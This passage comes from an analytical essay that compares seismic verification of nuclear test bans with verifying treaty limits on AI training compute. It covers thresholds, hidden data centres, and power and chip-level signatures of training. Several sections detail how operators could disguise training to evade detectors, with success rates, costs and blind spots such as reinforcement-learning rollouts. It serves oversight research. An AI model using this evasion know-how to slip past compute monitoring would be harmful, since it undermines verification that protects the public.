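FLOP measure an input to AI, so they are more like kilograms of plutonium than a bomb's yield, which is an output. A skilled bomb designer needs less plutonium than a beginner for the same explosion, just as a skilled AI developer needs fewer FLOP for the same capability. An AI monitor that worked like a seismometer would have to measure what a model can do, which nobody can do from outside the building.

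A small test can still gain military value as a country's knowledge grows, which is a milder form of the same problem. But a country builds that knowledge over decades, mostly from its own past tests, whereas AI developers constantly publish new training methods that anyone can use.

Detection has become easier for nuclear tests and harder for AI training runs. Better seismic networks have reduced the size of test that a state can hide, while the size of test worth hiding has changed little. With AI, the run worth hiding gets smaller each year, and satellites are not improving at finding small data centres at anything like the same rate.

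Satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts. By a rough calculation, a site of that size with 6,250 H100s could complete 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 740 days, the limit on a run's useful length under a treaty. If a dangerous ability takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, a hidden site below 10 megawatts is about six times too small to produce it. That gap would close in 20 months if training methods became three times as efficient each year, or in four and a half years if their efficiency grew 50 percent a year. More efficient chips would shorten both periods.

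Koopmanschap and Barten define a method's "enforcement breaking point" as the size of computation below which the method stops working. They divide enforcement into monitoring known facilities, preventing new chips from being diverted and finding hidden chips. As the computation needed for a violation falls, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check. Monitoring known facilities becomes more expensive but still works, because inspectors can check every chip, however few a violation requires.

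### Revising the threshold

A treaty body could lower the threshold as methods improve, but it would have to do so often. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, it halves about every seven and a half months, and a threshold left unrevised for a year would be three times too high. The body would also have to agree on the rate of improvement, which depends on the ability it is worried about, and a government with a promising model just under the threshold would have a reason to argue for a low estimate.

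If training methods improved threefold a year, the threshold would have to fall tenfold in a little over two years. It would then cover smaller runs, which are harder to find. In Parshall's example of 16-chip sites, finding a run a tenth the size takes about nine times as many inspections.

Commercial growth, by contrast, creates pressure to raise the limit. The largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, so a fixed limit covers more ordinary products each year, and a falling one covers more still. Whether that is acceptable depends on which danger the limit is meant to prevent. If the danger is an absolute ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, the limit has to fall as training methods improve. If the danger is that one country gets far ahead of its rivals, a run of a given size may matter less each year, and the limit could rise. The draft agreement on superintelligence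 starts from the first kind of danger.

### Holding the background still

A cap on chip production would limit the growth of background AI computing. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could halt the production of advanced AI chips because so few companies make the essential parts and machines. The world's stock of these chips would then stop growing, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would keep using the same share of it.

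Without new sales, the stock would shrink as chips wore out. Epoch AI ignores retired chips because new sales far outnumber them, but they would matter if sales stopped. If a tenth of the chips wore out each year, 50 million H100-equivalents would fall to about 30 million in five years. That shrinking background would be better for training monitors than the steady one seismologists have, but it wouldn't stop training methods from improving. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would drop to 1/243 of its present amount over the same five years, while the stock would drop only to about three-fifths. Each year of delay before a cap would also leave a larger stock when the cap began.

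### Declaring most of the stock

The total amount of AI computing matters less if operators declare most of it. Inspectors could then watch the declared chips where they are and search only for the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing capacity to come under control this way when an agreement begins.

Ownership is concentrated enough to make that plausible. Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The largest sites are also easy to spot. Epoch AI had used satellite images, building permits and company announcements to map about 26 percent of the world's capacity by the end of March 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the share at 46 percent by 3 December, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Mapped capacity grew faster than total capacity, but most of the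 operators on the map had no reason to hide.

The undeclared remainder would have to be very small. The table shows how quickly undeclared chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run if they all worked on it, assuming a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents.

| Undeclared share of the stock | H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10²⁶ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | 5 million | 14 hours |
| 1 percent | 500,000 | 6 days |
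| 0.1 percent | 50,000 | 58 days |
| 0.01 percent | 5,000 | 19 months |

Having 1 percent of chips undeclared is less alarming than the table suggests, because most of them would probably belong to many unconnected owners and no single evader could use them all. But a government that deliberately withheld chips could use all the chips it withheld, and it would need only about 7,900 H100-equivalents, or one in every 6,300 of the world's stock, to finish the run within a year. Researchers cannot yet trace every chip to an owner.

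## How explosions are told apart from earthquakes

After detecting a seismic event, seismologists must determine what caused it, a step they call discrimination. *Forensic Seismology and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Bowers and Selby, 2009) estimates that more than 20,000 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 3.5. Mining adds a few hundred explosions a year of magnitude 3 or more.

### What happens at the source

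An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in every direction, so the first P-wave should push the ground upward at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, so stations in some directions first record a push and stations in others first record a pull. The sliding also shakes the rock from side to side, which makes strong S-waves.

A perfectly spherical explosion in uniform rock would produce only P-waves. Real explosions also produce S-waves, and seismologists do not fully understand how. Some may come from cracks in the rock around the device, and some from P-waves that turn into S-waves when they hit the surface.

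The direction of the first ground movement is an unreliable test because noise easily hides it in a weak signal, and some earthquakes give the same result as an explosion. When one block rides up over another on a fault that slopes at about 45 degrees, every distant station records an upward push, because the waves that reach those stations left the source steeply downward.

### Depth and location

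Nobody can place a nuclear device more than about 10 kilometres underground, so a deeper event is almost certainly natural. The treaty's data centre sets aside events when it is 97.5 percent confident that they were deeper than this, but this removed only about 15 percent of the events in its bulletin. Depth is hard to measure from distant stations because a deeper event that happened slightly later would produce almost the same arrival times. Analysts can estimate depth better from echoes off the surface above the source, but picking out these echoes has proved harder than seismologists expected.

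Location is most useful at sea. If an event happened under deep water and underwater microphones with a clear path to it picked up no explosion, the data centre can dismiss it. On land, a position near a test site is only a reason to look closer. In February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 event occurred close to China's Lop Nur test site. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, found that its waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of past nuclear tests.

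### Body waves against surface waves

In the 1960s seismologists noticed that explosions make weaker surface waves than earthquakes whose P-waves are equally large. One reason is that a large earthquake breaks a long stretch of fault over several seconds, which produces more of the slow vibrations that travel along the surface. Analysts compare the body-wave magnitude m, from P-waves that vibrate about once a second, with the surface-wave magnitude Mₛ, from waves that take about 20 seconds per vibration. The data centre's experimental rule treats an event as an earthquake if

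Mₛ > 1.25m − 2.2

Applying the rule to magnitudes that Bowers and Selby report gives these results:

| Event | m | Mₛ | Mₛ on the dividing line | Side of the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indian test, 11 May 1998 | 5.0 | 3.32 | 4.05 | Explosion |
| Pakistani test, 28 May 1998 | 4.9 | 3.44 | 3.93 | Explosion |
| Earthquake near Lop Nur, 13 March 2003 | 4.3 | 3.63 | 3.18 | Earthquake |
| North Korean test, 9 October 2006 | 3.94 | 2.83 | 2.73 | Earthquake |

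The rule misclassifies the North Korean test by a margin of 0.1. Some observations and models suggest that the measurements for explosions and earthquakes may converge below about magnitude 4.5, although other researchers found that they stay separate in Nevada. Only nearby stations can record the surface waves from small explosions, and a large earthquake elsewhere can mask those waves for hours. An earthquake in Afghanistan masked the surface waves from Pakistan's test of 30 May 1998.

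Even when it produces no errors, the comparison leaves many events for analysts to examine, because it identifies only about 40 percent of events as earthquakes (Ogden, Selby and colleagues, 2025, *Calculating Full Moment Tensor Solutions using Earthquake and Announced Nuclear Test Datasets*).

### P-waves against S-waves

For smaller events, seismologists use the closer stations and compare the strength of the P-waves and S-waves at frequencies above about two vibrations a second. A high ratio of P to S suggests an explosion. At lower frequencies, the ratios for explosions and earthquakes are often too similar to tell them apart.

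The P-to-S ratio depends heavily on the rock between the source and the station, because some regions weaken S-waves more than others. Without earlier earthquakes to correct for this, a high ratio may reflect the path more than the source. P-waves from a single event can also differ by a factor of eight between sensors less than 100 kilometres apart, so averaging over several stations is safer.

Kitov and Rozhkov (2017), in *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks*, compared North Korea's six nuclear tests with six aftershocks of the last two tests. At frequencies above four vibrations a second, the two groups' averages differed by more than ten times the typical scatter within each group, and the chance of confusing them was negligible. They warn that the result does not carry over directly to ordinary earthquakes in the same area. Aftershocks matter to a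 monitor because a test can add to the background seismic activity around its own site. *North Korea's Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines* (Phelan, 2026) reports that scientists have recorded 1,399 earthquakes in the area since North Korea began testing.

The ratio of P-waves to S-waves is weak evidence when it comes from a single weak recording. The disputed event at Lop Nur in June 2020 had strong P-waves compared with its S-waves, and a US official called it "quite consistent" with a nuclear test. But Ben Dando, head of seismology at NORSAR, told Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, that a natural event was possible because the signal was weak and came from only one station. The Arms Control Association reports that NORSAR also said earthquakes can produce similar patterns in such cases.

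### Reconstructing the forces

The fullest test uses whole recordings from several stations to work out which forces acted at the source. Seismologists write these as a moment tensor, a three-by-three table of numbers. The table is symmetric, so only six of the nine numbers are independent. The three on its diagonal describe pushes and pulls along the three directions of space, and their average measures the change in volume:

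volume part = (Mxx + Myy + Mzz) / 3

An ideal explosion pushes equally in all three directions, so its values might be 1, 1 and 1, and the volume part, which is their average, is 1. Slip on a fault moves rock without expanding it, so its values might be 1, −1 and 0, which average to zero. When an underground cavity collapses, the volume part is negative.

A computer tries different moment tensors, calculates the ground motion each would cause at each station, and keeps the one that best fits the recordings. Ogden and colleagues did this for North Korea's six nuclear tests, a collapse after the last test, and five earthquakes in the region. Expansion made up at least half of the source in every test and the earthquakes were mostly slip, so the tests, the collapse, and the earthquakes formed separate groups.

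The result depends on the analysts' choices, however. When Ogden and colleagues used a different range of frequencies for the collapse, the best fit became an explosion. With different timing corrections, it looked mainly like an earthquake. Both alternatives matched the recordings less well, though the explosion was still a reasonable match. For shallow events, some of the six numbers hardly affect the surface waves used in the calculation, so analysts can't determine them from the recordings. Alvizuri (2025), also of NORSAR, therefore calculates a range of possible sources for each event, and the range may include more than one type.

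### The 99 percent figure

Hoggard, Scealy and Delbridge (2024) improved this method of separating explosions from earthquakes in *Seismic moment tensor classification using elliptical distribution functions on the hypersphere*. The researchers, from the Australian National University and Los Alamos National Laboratory, used existing catalogues of events in the western United States. The Royal Astronomical Society's press release *End of nuclear secrecy?* gives the numbers as 140 explosions and 1,149 earthquakes.

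The researchers treated the six numbers in each moment tensor as the coordinates of a point and scaled them so that every point lay at the same distance from the centre. This removes the size of the event and keeps only the pattern of forces. The points lie on a hypersphere, the equivalent of a sphere's surface in six dimensions, where explosions cluster in one area and earthquakes in another. Hoggard and colleagues found that these clusters are stretched, not round as earlier methods assumed, so they fitted elliptical shapes to them and calculated which cluster each event more probably belonged to.

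The method correctly classified 99 percent of the explosions and 98 percent of the earthquakes. It missed two explosions: a nuclear test called Crowdie in 1983 and a chemical explosion in a deep borehole in 2018. The success rate for explosions was previously 82 percent, or about 25 misses. The method also identified all six North Korean tests, which is encouraging because they took place in a different part of the world.

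The study measured how well explosions can be told apart from earthquakes, although the press release's headline calls underground tests "99% detectable". It did not measure detection, because all 140 explosions were already in a catalogue with a moment tensor, and a test too weak to give one would not be in the sample.

The 2 percent error for earthquakes also matters more than it seems, because earthquakes are so common. If a year brings E explosions and Q earthquakes, the share of flagged events that really are explosions is

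0.99E / (0.99E + 0.02Q)

With one explosion and 20,000 earthquakes, the method would flag about 400 earthquakes along with the explosion. This assumes that the error rate holds worldwide and that every event is recorded well enough. The method is still useful for screening, as Hoggard and colleagues propose, because analysts would have about 400 events to study instead of 20,000.

A second test could shorten that list. If it also wrongly flagged 2 percent of earthquakes, and its errors were independent of the first test's, only eight would remain. In practice more would remain, because the tests wrongly flag some of the same earthquakes. Shallow earthquakes in which one block of rock rides up over another can look like explosions in their first movements, the shape of their P-waves, and the comparison of body-wave and surface-wave magnitudes.

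### Mining blasts and collapses

A mining blast is also an explosion, so a high ratio of P to S waves can't distinguish it from a nuclear test. Analysts look instead for patterns typical of mining. If charges go off every 0.05 seconds, their waves reinforce one another at 20 hertz and its multiples, which can leave evenly spaced peaks in the recording's spectrum. Blasts also recur at known mines, and the treaty asks states to voluntarily report any single chemical explosion of 300 tonnes or more.

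A single large chemical charge has none of these regular peaks, so analysts need to detect radioactive material to tell it from a nuclear test. Mine collapses are another common problem because they look like explosions on several of the usual tests. The first ground movement and a full reconstruction of the forces can show that the rock moved inward, as it does in a collapse.

The sinking of the Russian submarine *Kursk* in August 2000 shows how much a spectrum can reveal about an explosion. Seismologists recorded two events in the Barents Sea, about two and a quarter minutes apart. The spectrum of the larger event had peaks about 1.45 vibrations a second apart, which matched a gas bubble expanding and contracting under water. Gaps at 6 and 12 vibrations a second showed that the explosion was on the sea floor. It was equivalent to about five tonnes of TNT. Some researchers had misread the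 first movement as inward, which Bowers and Selby attribute to filters that made the weak initial push hard to see.

### North Korea's first test

North Korea announced its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. The test was a hard case for seismologists because the explosion was below magnitude 4 and nobody had tested at the site before.

| Test | Finding | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depth | A station in China recorded a surface wave typical of shallow sources, and P-waves at several distant stations lacked clear echoes | Shallow explosion or earthquake |
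| First movement | P-waves and surface waves fitted an outward push | Explosion likely, shallow earthquake possible |
| P-waves against S-waves | The ratio was outside the range for earthquakes in two studies | Explosion |
| Body waves against surface waves | The event was at the edge of the earthquake group | Unclear |
| Forces at the source | Expansion made up at least half of the source | Explosion |

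The Chinese station had not recorded the same surface wave from a deeper earthquake nearby, which strengthens the evidence that this event was shallow. Ogden and colleagues analysed the forces much later. Four of the five results fit an explosion, and two of them clearly favour one. The fifth, the comparison of magnitudes, doesn't contradict them because it becomes unreliable at this size. But a data centre that used only that comparison would have dismissed a nuclear test as an earthquake.

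### Four decades of doubtful events

When experts met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss a test ban, they recognised that seismology might be the only way to identify underground explosions. Early work with stations near the American test site was discouraging. Then an array of sensors in Wyoming recorded clear P-waves from explosions in Kazakhstan and Algeria, and researchers turned to distant stations. From the late 1970s, they returned to closer stations because they were interested in smaller explosions.

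Sykes (2002), in *Four decades of progress in seismic identification help verify the CTBT*, reviewed 72 questionable events since 1960. He concluded that seismologists could identify virtually all events that might be nuclear explosions of military significance, according to Innovations Report's *Great Progress Made by Seismologists in Identifying Violations of Nuclear Test Ban*. Seven years later, Bowers and Selby similarly found that no single method always works, but a skilled combination usually identifies the source. Sykes's conclusion is limited to explosions of military significance, which excludes events as small as the one at Lop Nur in 2020.

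The March 2003 earthquake near Lop Nur is an example of such a combination. Like an explosion's, its P-waves were simple and pushed the ground upward at distant stations, and the data centre's bulletin gave no surface-wave magnitude. Researchers measured one from 12 stations, then modelled surface waves from 16 and found slip on a sloping fault about 6 kilometres down.

### Why these tests are hard to defeat

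The best seismic tests have two properties that make them hard to defeat.

**The signal comes from the mechanism of the source.** A tester can choose the depth, the rock and the size of the device, and can weaken all the waves by exploding it in a large chamber. But the explosion still pushes outward, and the tester can't replace that push with the slip along a fault that causes an earthquake. Stress already stored in the rock sometimes blurs the difference. India's test in May 1998 released such stress, which probably explains why its surface waves were upside down at every station that recorded them. Its ratio of P to S waves and its magnitudes still matched those of an explosion. Weakening the signal remains the tester's best option, because analysts need clear waves to recognise the mechanism.

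**Analysts can calibrate their methods on known cases.** Governments carried out more than 1,500 underground nuclear tests in the three decades after the early 1960s, and earthquakes are plentiful. Ford, Dreger and Walter's early comparison of moment tensors, *Identifying isotropic events using a regional moment tensor inversion*, covered only 17 explosions, 12 earthquakes and three collapses. Hoggard and colleagues had enough events to measure both how often explosions are mistaken for earthquakes and how often earthquakes are mistaken for explosions. Calibration partly makes up for gaps in theory, since the ratio of P to S was useful before anyone could fully explain an explosion's S-waves. But most past tests took place at a few sites, and their designers usually had no reason to hide the seismic signal. A secret test might differ from them, so error rates from Nevada are only a guide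 to error rates elsewhere.

An equivalent test for AI would need a signal that an operator cannot remove without giving up the training run. It would also need enough known examples of training and of other computing to measure the test's error rate.

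## How training is told apart from other computing

Seismologists can tell an explosion from an earthquake because the two move rock differently. But chips do much the same arithmetic whether they are training a model or answering users' questions, so a monitor has to look at how the work is organised. Training usually follows a regular cycle that shows in a data centre's power draw, and researchers have begun to measure how reliably instruments can detect that cycle.

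### The rhythm of training

When thousands of chips train one model, each chip works through its own share of the examples in every step, and then all of them exchange results. According to *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026), no chip can start the next step until every chip has finished the current one. Chips usually draw more power while they calculate than while they wait for results, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls with each step.

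Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modelled this cycle from published measurements. It repeats about once a second. Calculation takes up 55 to 80 percent of it, and power falls by about 30 percent during the exchange. If the servers for 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts, their load would drop by about 3 megawatts in each cycle.

Other engineers describe the swing differently. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing such swings to protect the grid, reports that large clusters can lose 80 to 95 percent of their load within a fraction of a second. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes a brief spike during the exchange instead of a drop. In all three accounts, though, the change repeats with every training step.

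Serving users produces no such rhythm. The software that runs a finished model keeps adding new requests and removing completed ones, so the work in each step keeps changing, and separate servers do not wait for one another. Variations that are out of step mostly cancel. If N chips each vary by an amount a, the total varies by

N × a

when they are in step, but only by about

√N × a

when they are not. With 10,000 chips that each vary by 300 watts, that is 3 megawatts in step and about 30 kilowatts out of step. Ordinary cloud computing is smoother still, because it consists of millions of tiny jobs whose total load changes over minutes or hours.

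In a year of precise measurements, the American utility Dominion recorded a rhythm of this kind, repeating about every two and a half seconds. Engineers first mistook it for a stability problem in the grid, according to the review *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026).

If a training run spans several campuses that exchange results after every step, the same rhythm should appear at each campus. Sites that train separately between exchanges, as Covenant-72B's did, would not share a rhythm, but the chips within each site could still produce one.

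### Detecting the rhythm at the power meter

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* simulated five-minute power-meter recordings of a building. In half of them, one large training run accounted for 90 percent of the building's peak power. In the other half, inference replaced that run. Several small training jobs shared the remaining power in every recording.

Training with a perfectly steady rhythm would produce a peak at a single frequency. Real training speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links become congested, so the peak drifts. A test for a fixed peak detected 98 percent of runs without drift, but only 59 percent of runs with slight drift and 23 percent of runs with more.

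The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar that follows a moving peak. It cuts the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each and finds the path through them with the highest score:

V = (1/36) × [Σ Lⱼ − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|]

Here kⱼ is the frequency band the path occupies in frame j. Lⱼ is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the signal's strength in that band and its strength in a typical band in the same frame. The penalty λ, set to 1, applies to each band the path moves between frames. A real rhythm drifts slowly, so its path incurs little penalty. Random noise also has peaks, but they appear at unrelated frequencies from one frame to the next. The alarm threshold was about 0.91, which a steady peak reaches if it is two and a half times as strong as a typical band.

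When the operator did not try to hide, this tracker caught every run with little or moderate drift and 96 percent of those with the most drift. Its false-alarm rate was 1 percent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. Averaging over a full second had almost the same effect, because it blends the high and low parts of the cycle. Ordinary utility meters are far too slow, so this method needs a special meter, which the host would have to allow.

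### Readings from single chips

A single chip barely shows the power rhythm of training, because it has no other chips to wait for. On one A100 drawing about 370 watts, power varied by only a few watts over the training cycle. Studies of single chips therefore look for differences within a training step. Training and inference both run examples through the model in a forward pass, but training also needs a backward pass to calculate how each weight should change, and then updates the weights.

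In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI computing, taking 10 million readings a second. Software then sorted the recordings into training, inference and everything else. On models it had not seen before, the software was right 97 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for always answering "training".

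The weight update made training easiest to recognise. Moving data to and from memory limits the speed of this step, so the chip briefly draws less current. Detecting the dip does not require an especially fast instrument, and accuracy was still about 95 percent when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256.

During inference, a model first reads the prompt and then generates its answer one token at a time. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only the reading of prompts, so the 97 percent figure does not measure how often their software would mistake text generation for training.

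Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded nine of these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, and their software separated training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It also recognised training on types of chip that were new to it, with at least 99 percent accuracy when nobody had disguised the work, so a monitoring system would not have to be developed again from scratch for every new product. But the operator's own software normally reports these readings and could report false ones, so the method depends on secure hardware that nobody has yet built.

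### What a disguise costs

All these tests become less accurate when the operator tries to disguise training. The tracker at the power meter caught at least 95 percent of runs in 43 of the 46 disguised cases. The strongest disguise hid 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but the tracker still caught 87 percent of those runs within a day.

Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, training their software on three at a time and testing it on the fourth. It detected at least 99 percent of the recordings for three of the disguises, but between 48 and 88 percent for the hardest. Adding a rule to detect the dip during the weight update raised that figure to at least 98 percent.

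Rahman and Tajdari ran a longer contest of five rounds, alternately inventing disguises and improving the detector. In the last round, the imagined evader could study the detector's inner workings. The detector's accuracy on the hardest disguises it had not seen was 43 to 87 percent, but it caught all of them once it had examples. Training on several chips at once was much harder to hide. The detector caught it at least 99.6 percent of the time, because the traffic between chips gives further evidence. Large runs need many chips, so the runs that matter most for a compute limit are probably among the easier ones to detect.

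Disguising a training run also slows it down. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so a run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. In the power-meter study, one disguise needed 93 percent more computation and another needed 267 percent more. The researchers measured both increases on a model with only 30 million weights, so the increase for a large model could be quite different.

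With these penalties, an evader with a fixed number of chips and a fixed deadline could complete a run only about a quarter to three-quarters as large as it otherwise could. That is a real obstacle, but it shrinks as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, they make up for the 93 percent penalty in about seven months and the 267 percent penalty in about 14.

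Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use limits how well training can be disguised. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much as inference. But a monitor would have to know how many tokens the chip was processing and allow for differences in the energy per operation, which varied by a factor of almost 25 when Kimpson and colleagues tested an A100.

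### Checking work against a declaration

A monitor can ask the operator what the chips are supposed to be doing, so that it doesn't have to recognise every kind of disguised training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this idea on an H200 with the same kind of probe. The software learned only from recordings of permitted work (reading prompts, generating text and standing idle), then flagged anything that looked different.

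The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including five kinds of disguised training. Kimpson also inserted 188 short episodes of training, some only five seconds long, into ordinary inference. The software detected all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted use, though the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time.

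The method depends on good recordings of permitted work. If the recordings leave out a lawful activity, the monitor may raise an alarm whenever the operator does it. One version without recordings of an idle chip was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the idle time. Such false alarms are inconvenient but obvious. If the recordings include forbidden training, however, the monitor can treat it as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and later test the monitor with training of their own. Kimpson compares this to inspecting nuclear warheads against a reference warhead, which inspectors must first confirm is genuine.

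The recordings also need to cover several days. When Kimpson used short recordings from a single day, the software flagged 29 percent of the same lawful work on other days. The model in these experiments had 168 million weights and ran on one chip, whereas a commercial data centre runs many models under changing demand. The data centre's operator would have to declare and record much more, and Kimpson did not test the method under those conditions.

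An alarm from this system means the chip did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. The system raised alarms almost continuously during ordinary non-AI computing that had not been declared. Kimpson compares these alarms to anomalies in the IAEA's nuclear inspections, which prompt an investigation but do not establish a violation.

The same study shows how badly a detector can perform under new conditions. Kimpson applied two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's software to the new recordings. The version trained on disguised examples caught the hidden training but also flagged all the lawful prompt reading. The version trained without them flagged only 2.4 percent of the prompt reading but missed the hardest hidden run completely. These failures occurred even though both studies used an H200 provided by Amodo and similar probes.

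### False alarms across many data centres

A test that rarely makes mistakes can still produce many false alarms if inspectors use it often. Suppose they test 1,000 innocent data centres every day with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. They should expect

1,000 × 0.001 = 1

false alarm a day, or 365 a year. That is close to the 400 earthquakes a year that the seismic method with a 2 percent error rate would wrongly flag.

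Suppose that one of the 1,000 is training secretly and that the test has an 87 percent chance of catching it on any day. The table shows how the false-alarm rate affects the chance that an alarm is real.

| False-alarm rate per day | Expected false alarms per day | Share of alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 percent | 1 | 47 percent |
| 1 percent | 10 | 8 percent |
| 3 percent | 30 | 3 percent |

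Rahman and Tajdari's detector had a false-alarm rate of about 3 percent, so inspectors could not act on its individual alarms. Monitoring every chip separately makes the problem worse. Kimpson's experiment produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. The rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but even one a hundred times lower would give inspectors about 11 false alarms an hour to check. They would have to combine evidence from many chips before deciding that anything was wrong.

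Repeating the test helps if the errors are random. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, a data centre with no hidden training run has a one-in-a-million chance of false alarms on any given pair of consecutive days. Among 1,000 such data centres, that would happen about once in three years. The data centre with the hidden run would have a 76 percent chance of an alarm on both days.

Real errors are unlikely to be this random, because some lawful work also runs in regular cycles. The power-meter study tested five loads that resembled training but did not train a model, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. Each of three detection rules flagged every load at least 97 percent of the time. If 10 of the 1,000 data centres ran such loads, they would add about ten false alarms a day, always from the same sites. Inspectors could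 investigate each site once and list its known cycles, but they might then ignore real training at the same frequency.

### How robust the signature is

The best seismic tests rely on how explosions work and on many known cases. Identifying training by its power signature has a weaker basis in both respects.

The power meter detects the regular schedule that training usually follows. An operator can change that schedule and still train a model, but doing so has drawbacks. The power-meter study did not cover training that abandons regular steps. Batteries that smooth the load for the grid may also hide the rhythm, even if the operator is not trying to conceal anything. In that case, inspectors would need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

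Other equipment can produce rhythms too. Dominion once recorded an oscillation of almost 15 cycles a second that lasted about two hours, and the data centre's owner traced it to backup power units. The A100's own power control cycles 0.31 to 0.45 times a second, a range that includes the 0.4 cycles a second in Dominion's yearlong record. The power controls of separate chips are not synchronized, so their combined effect should be small in a large cluster.

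The backward pass and the weight update are more direct signs of training, because the usual way of training a neural network requires both. A disguise can make them harder to see, but it can't remove them without ending the training. Detecting them still doesn't prove that a model improved. Kimpson ran full training steps and discarded every update, and the monitor flagged them just as it flagged real training.

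A seismic signal also gives an estimate of the explosion's size, but the training rhythm does not show how many FLOP a run used, and the run's total energy use sets only a loose limit on that number. The rhythm is therefore most useful at a data centre that has declared that it does no training. If a treaty allows training below some threshold, the tracker will also detect lawful runs, and inspectors will need other evidence to measure their size.

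Calibration data are also scarce. The facility-level study of AI training used simulations, and no one had checked its model of inference against real measurements. Data-centre owners have such measurements but keep them private. The other studies used real chips, but two measured only one chip at a time, and Rahman and Tajdari used eight at most.

This shortage of recordings is easier to fix than the one in seismology. Anyone with enough chips can record thousands of training runs, whereas carrying out nuclear tests to improve a detector would break the norm it is meant to protect. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson have published their recordings. But AI hardware and software change every year, so a library of training signatures would need constant updating, while a recording of a 1960s explosion is still useful.

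### Reinforcement learning looks like serving users

All these tests assume that training and inference are separate. Reinforcement learning mixes them, because the model has to write many attempts at a problem before it can learn from them, so most of a training step may be spent generating text.

In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) found that rollouts took 49 percent of step time for ordinary answers and 58 percent for longer reasoning. Earlier measurements they collected range from about 70 to more than 90 percent. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65 to 72 percent.

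Reinforcement learning can also take up most of a small project's computing time for training. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two models that developers adapted to reason in Cantonese. The main reinforcement learning stage used 1,697 chip-hours, compared with 327 for all the project's ordinary training. Generating text took 81 percent of the time in a typical reinforcement learning step for the smaller model and 87 percent for the larger.

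These are shares of time, and writing the attempts takes a smaller share of the FLOP. In the earlier example of a model with 100 billion weights, it took only about a quarter of the FLOP in reinforcement learning. A chip performs fewer operations per second when it generates tokens, because it produces them one after another and spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. A treaty that counted only the computation for changing the weights would leave out that quarter of the FLOP, but possibly most of the chip time.

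Long periods of generating text make it harder to find the training rhythm. For the smaller Cantonese model, a typical step lasted 462 seconds, including 373 seconds of generation. If every chip generated text at the same time, a randomly chosen five-minute recording would have a 16 percent chance of containing only generation. For the larger model, which spent 770 seconds of an 889-second step on generation, the chance would be 53 percent. With the five-second recordings used for single chips, the chance would be 80 percent for the smaller model and 86 percent for the larger one.

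A continuous monitor might still detect the weight updates between these periods. Kimpson's system detected training episodes of only a few seconds, so it might notice updates on a chip whose operator had declared only inference. A power meter for the whole building might be less likely to detect them. In some newer systems, one group of chips generates text continuously while another updates the weights, so the building as a whole never switches between the two. According to Gholipour and colleagues, one system also borrows idle chips from the group that serves users.

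Generating text for reinforcement learning differs from serving the public in ways a monitor might use. The model's attempts at problems start in large batches, whereas users' requests arrive at unpredictable times. Many chips then finish early and wait for the longest answers. The larger Cantonese model averaged about 3,700 tokens per attempt, but some attempts reached the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the time. Power use might therefore rise at the start of each batch and tail off over several minutes. None of the four detection studies lists reinforcement learning among its training runs, so their accuracy figures do not show whether this pattern is a reliable sign of it.

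Treaty writers would also have to decide whether generating text for reinforcement learning counts as training. The test-ban treaty avoids a similar question by banning every nuclear explosion, but a limit on training has to allow inference, because that is how people use the models. If generating this text counts as training, the same computation could be lawful or forbidden depending on what the operator does with the text afterwards. Inspectors could not learn that from a power meter and would have to trace how the operator used the text.

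## Monitoring from outside and monitoring that needs the host

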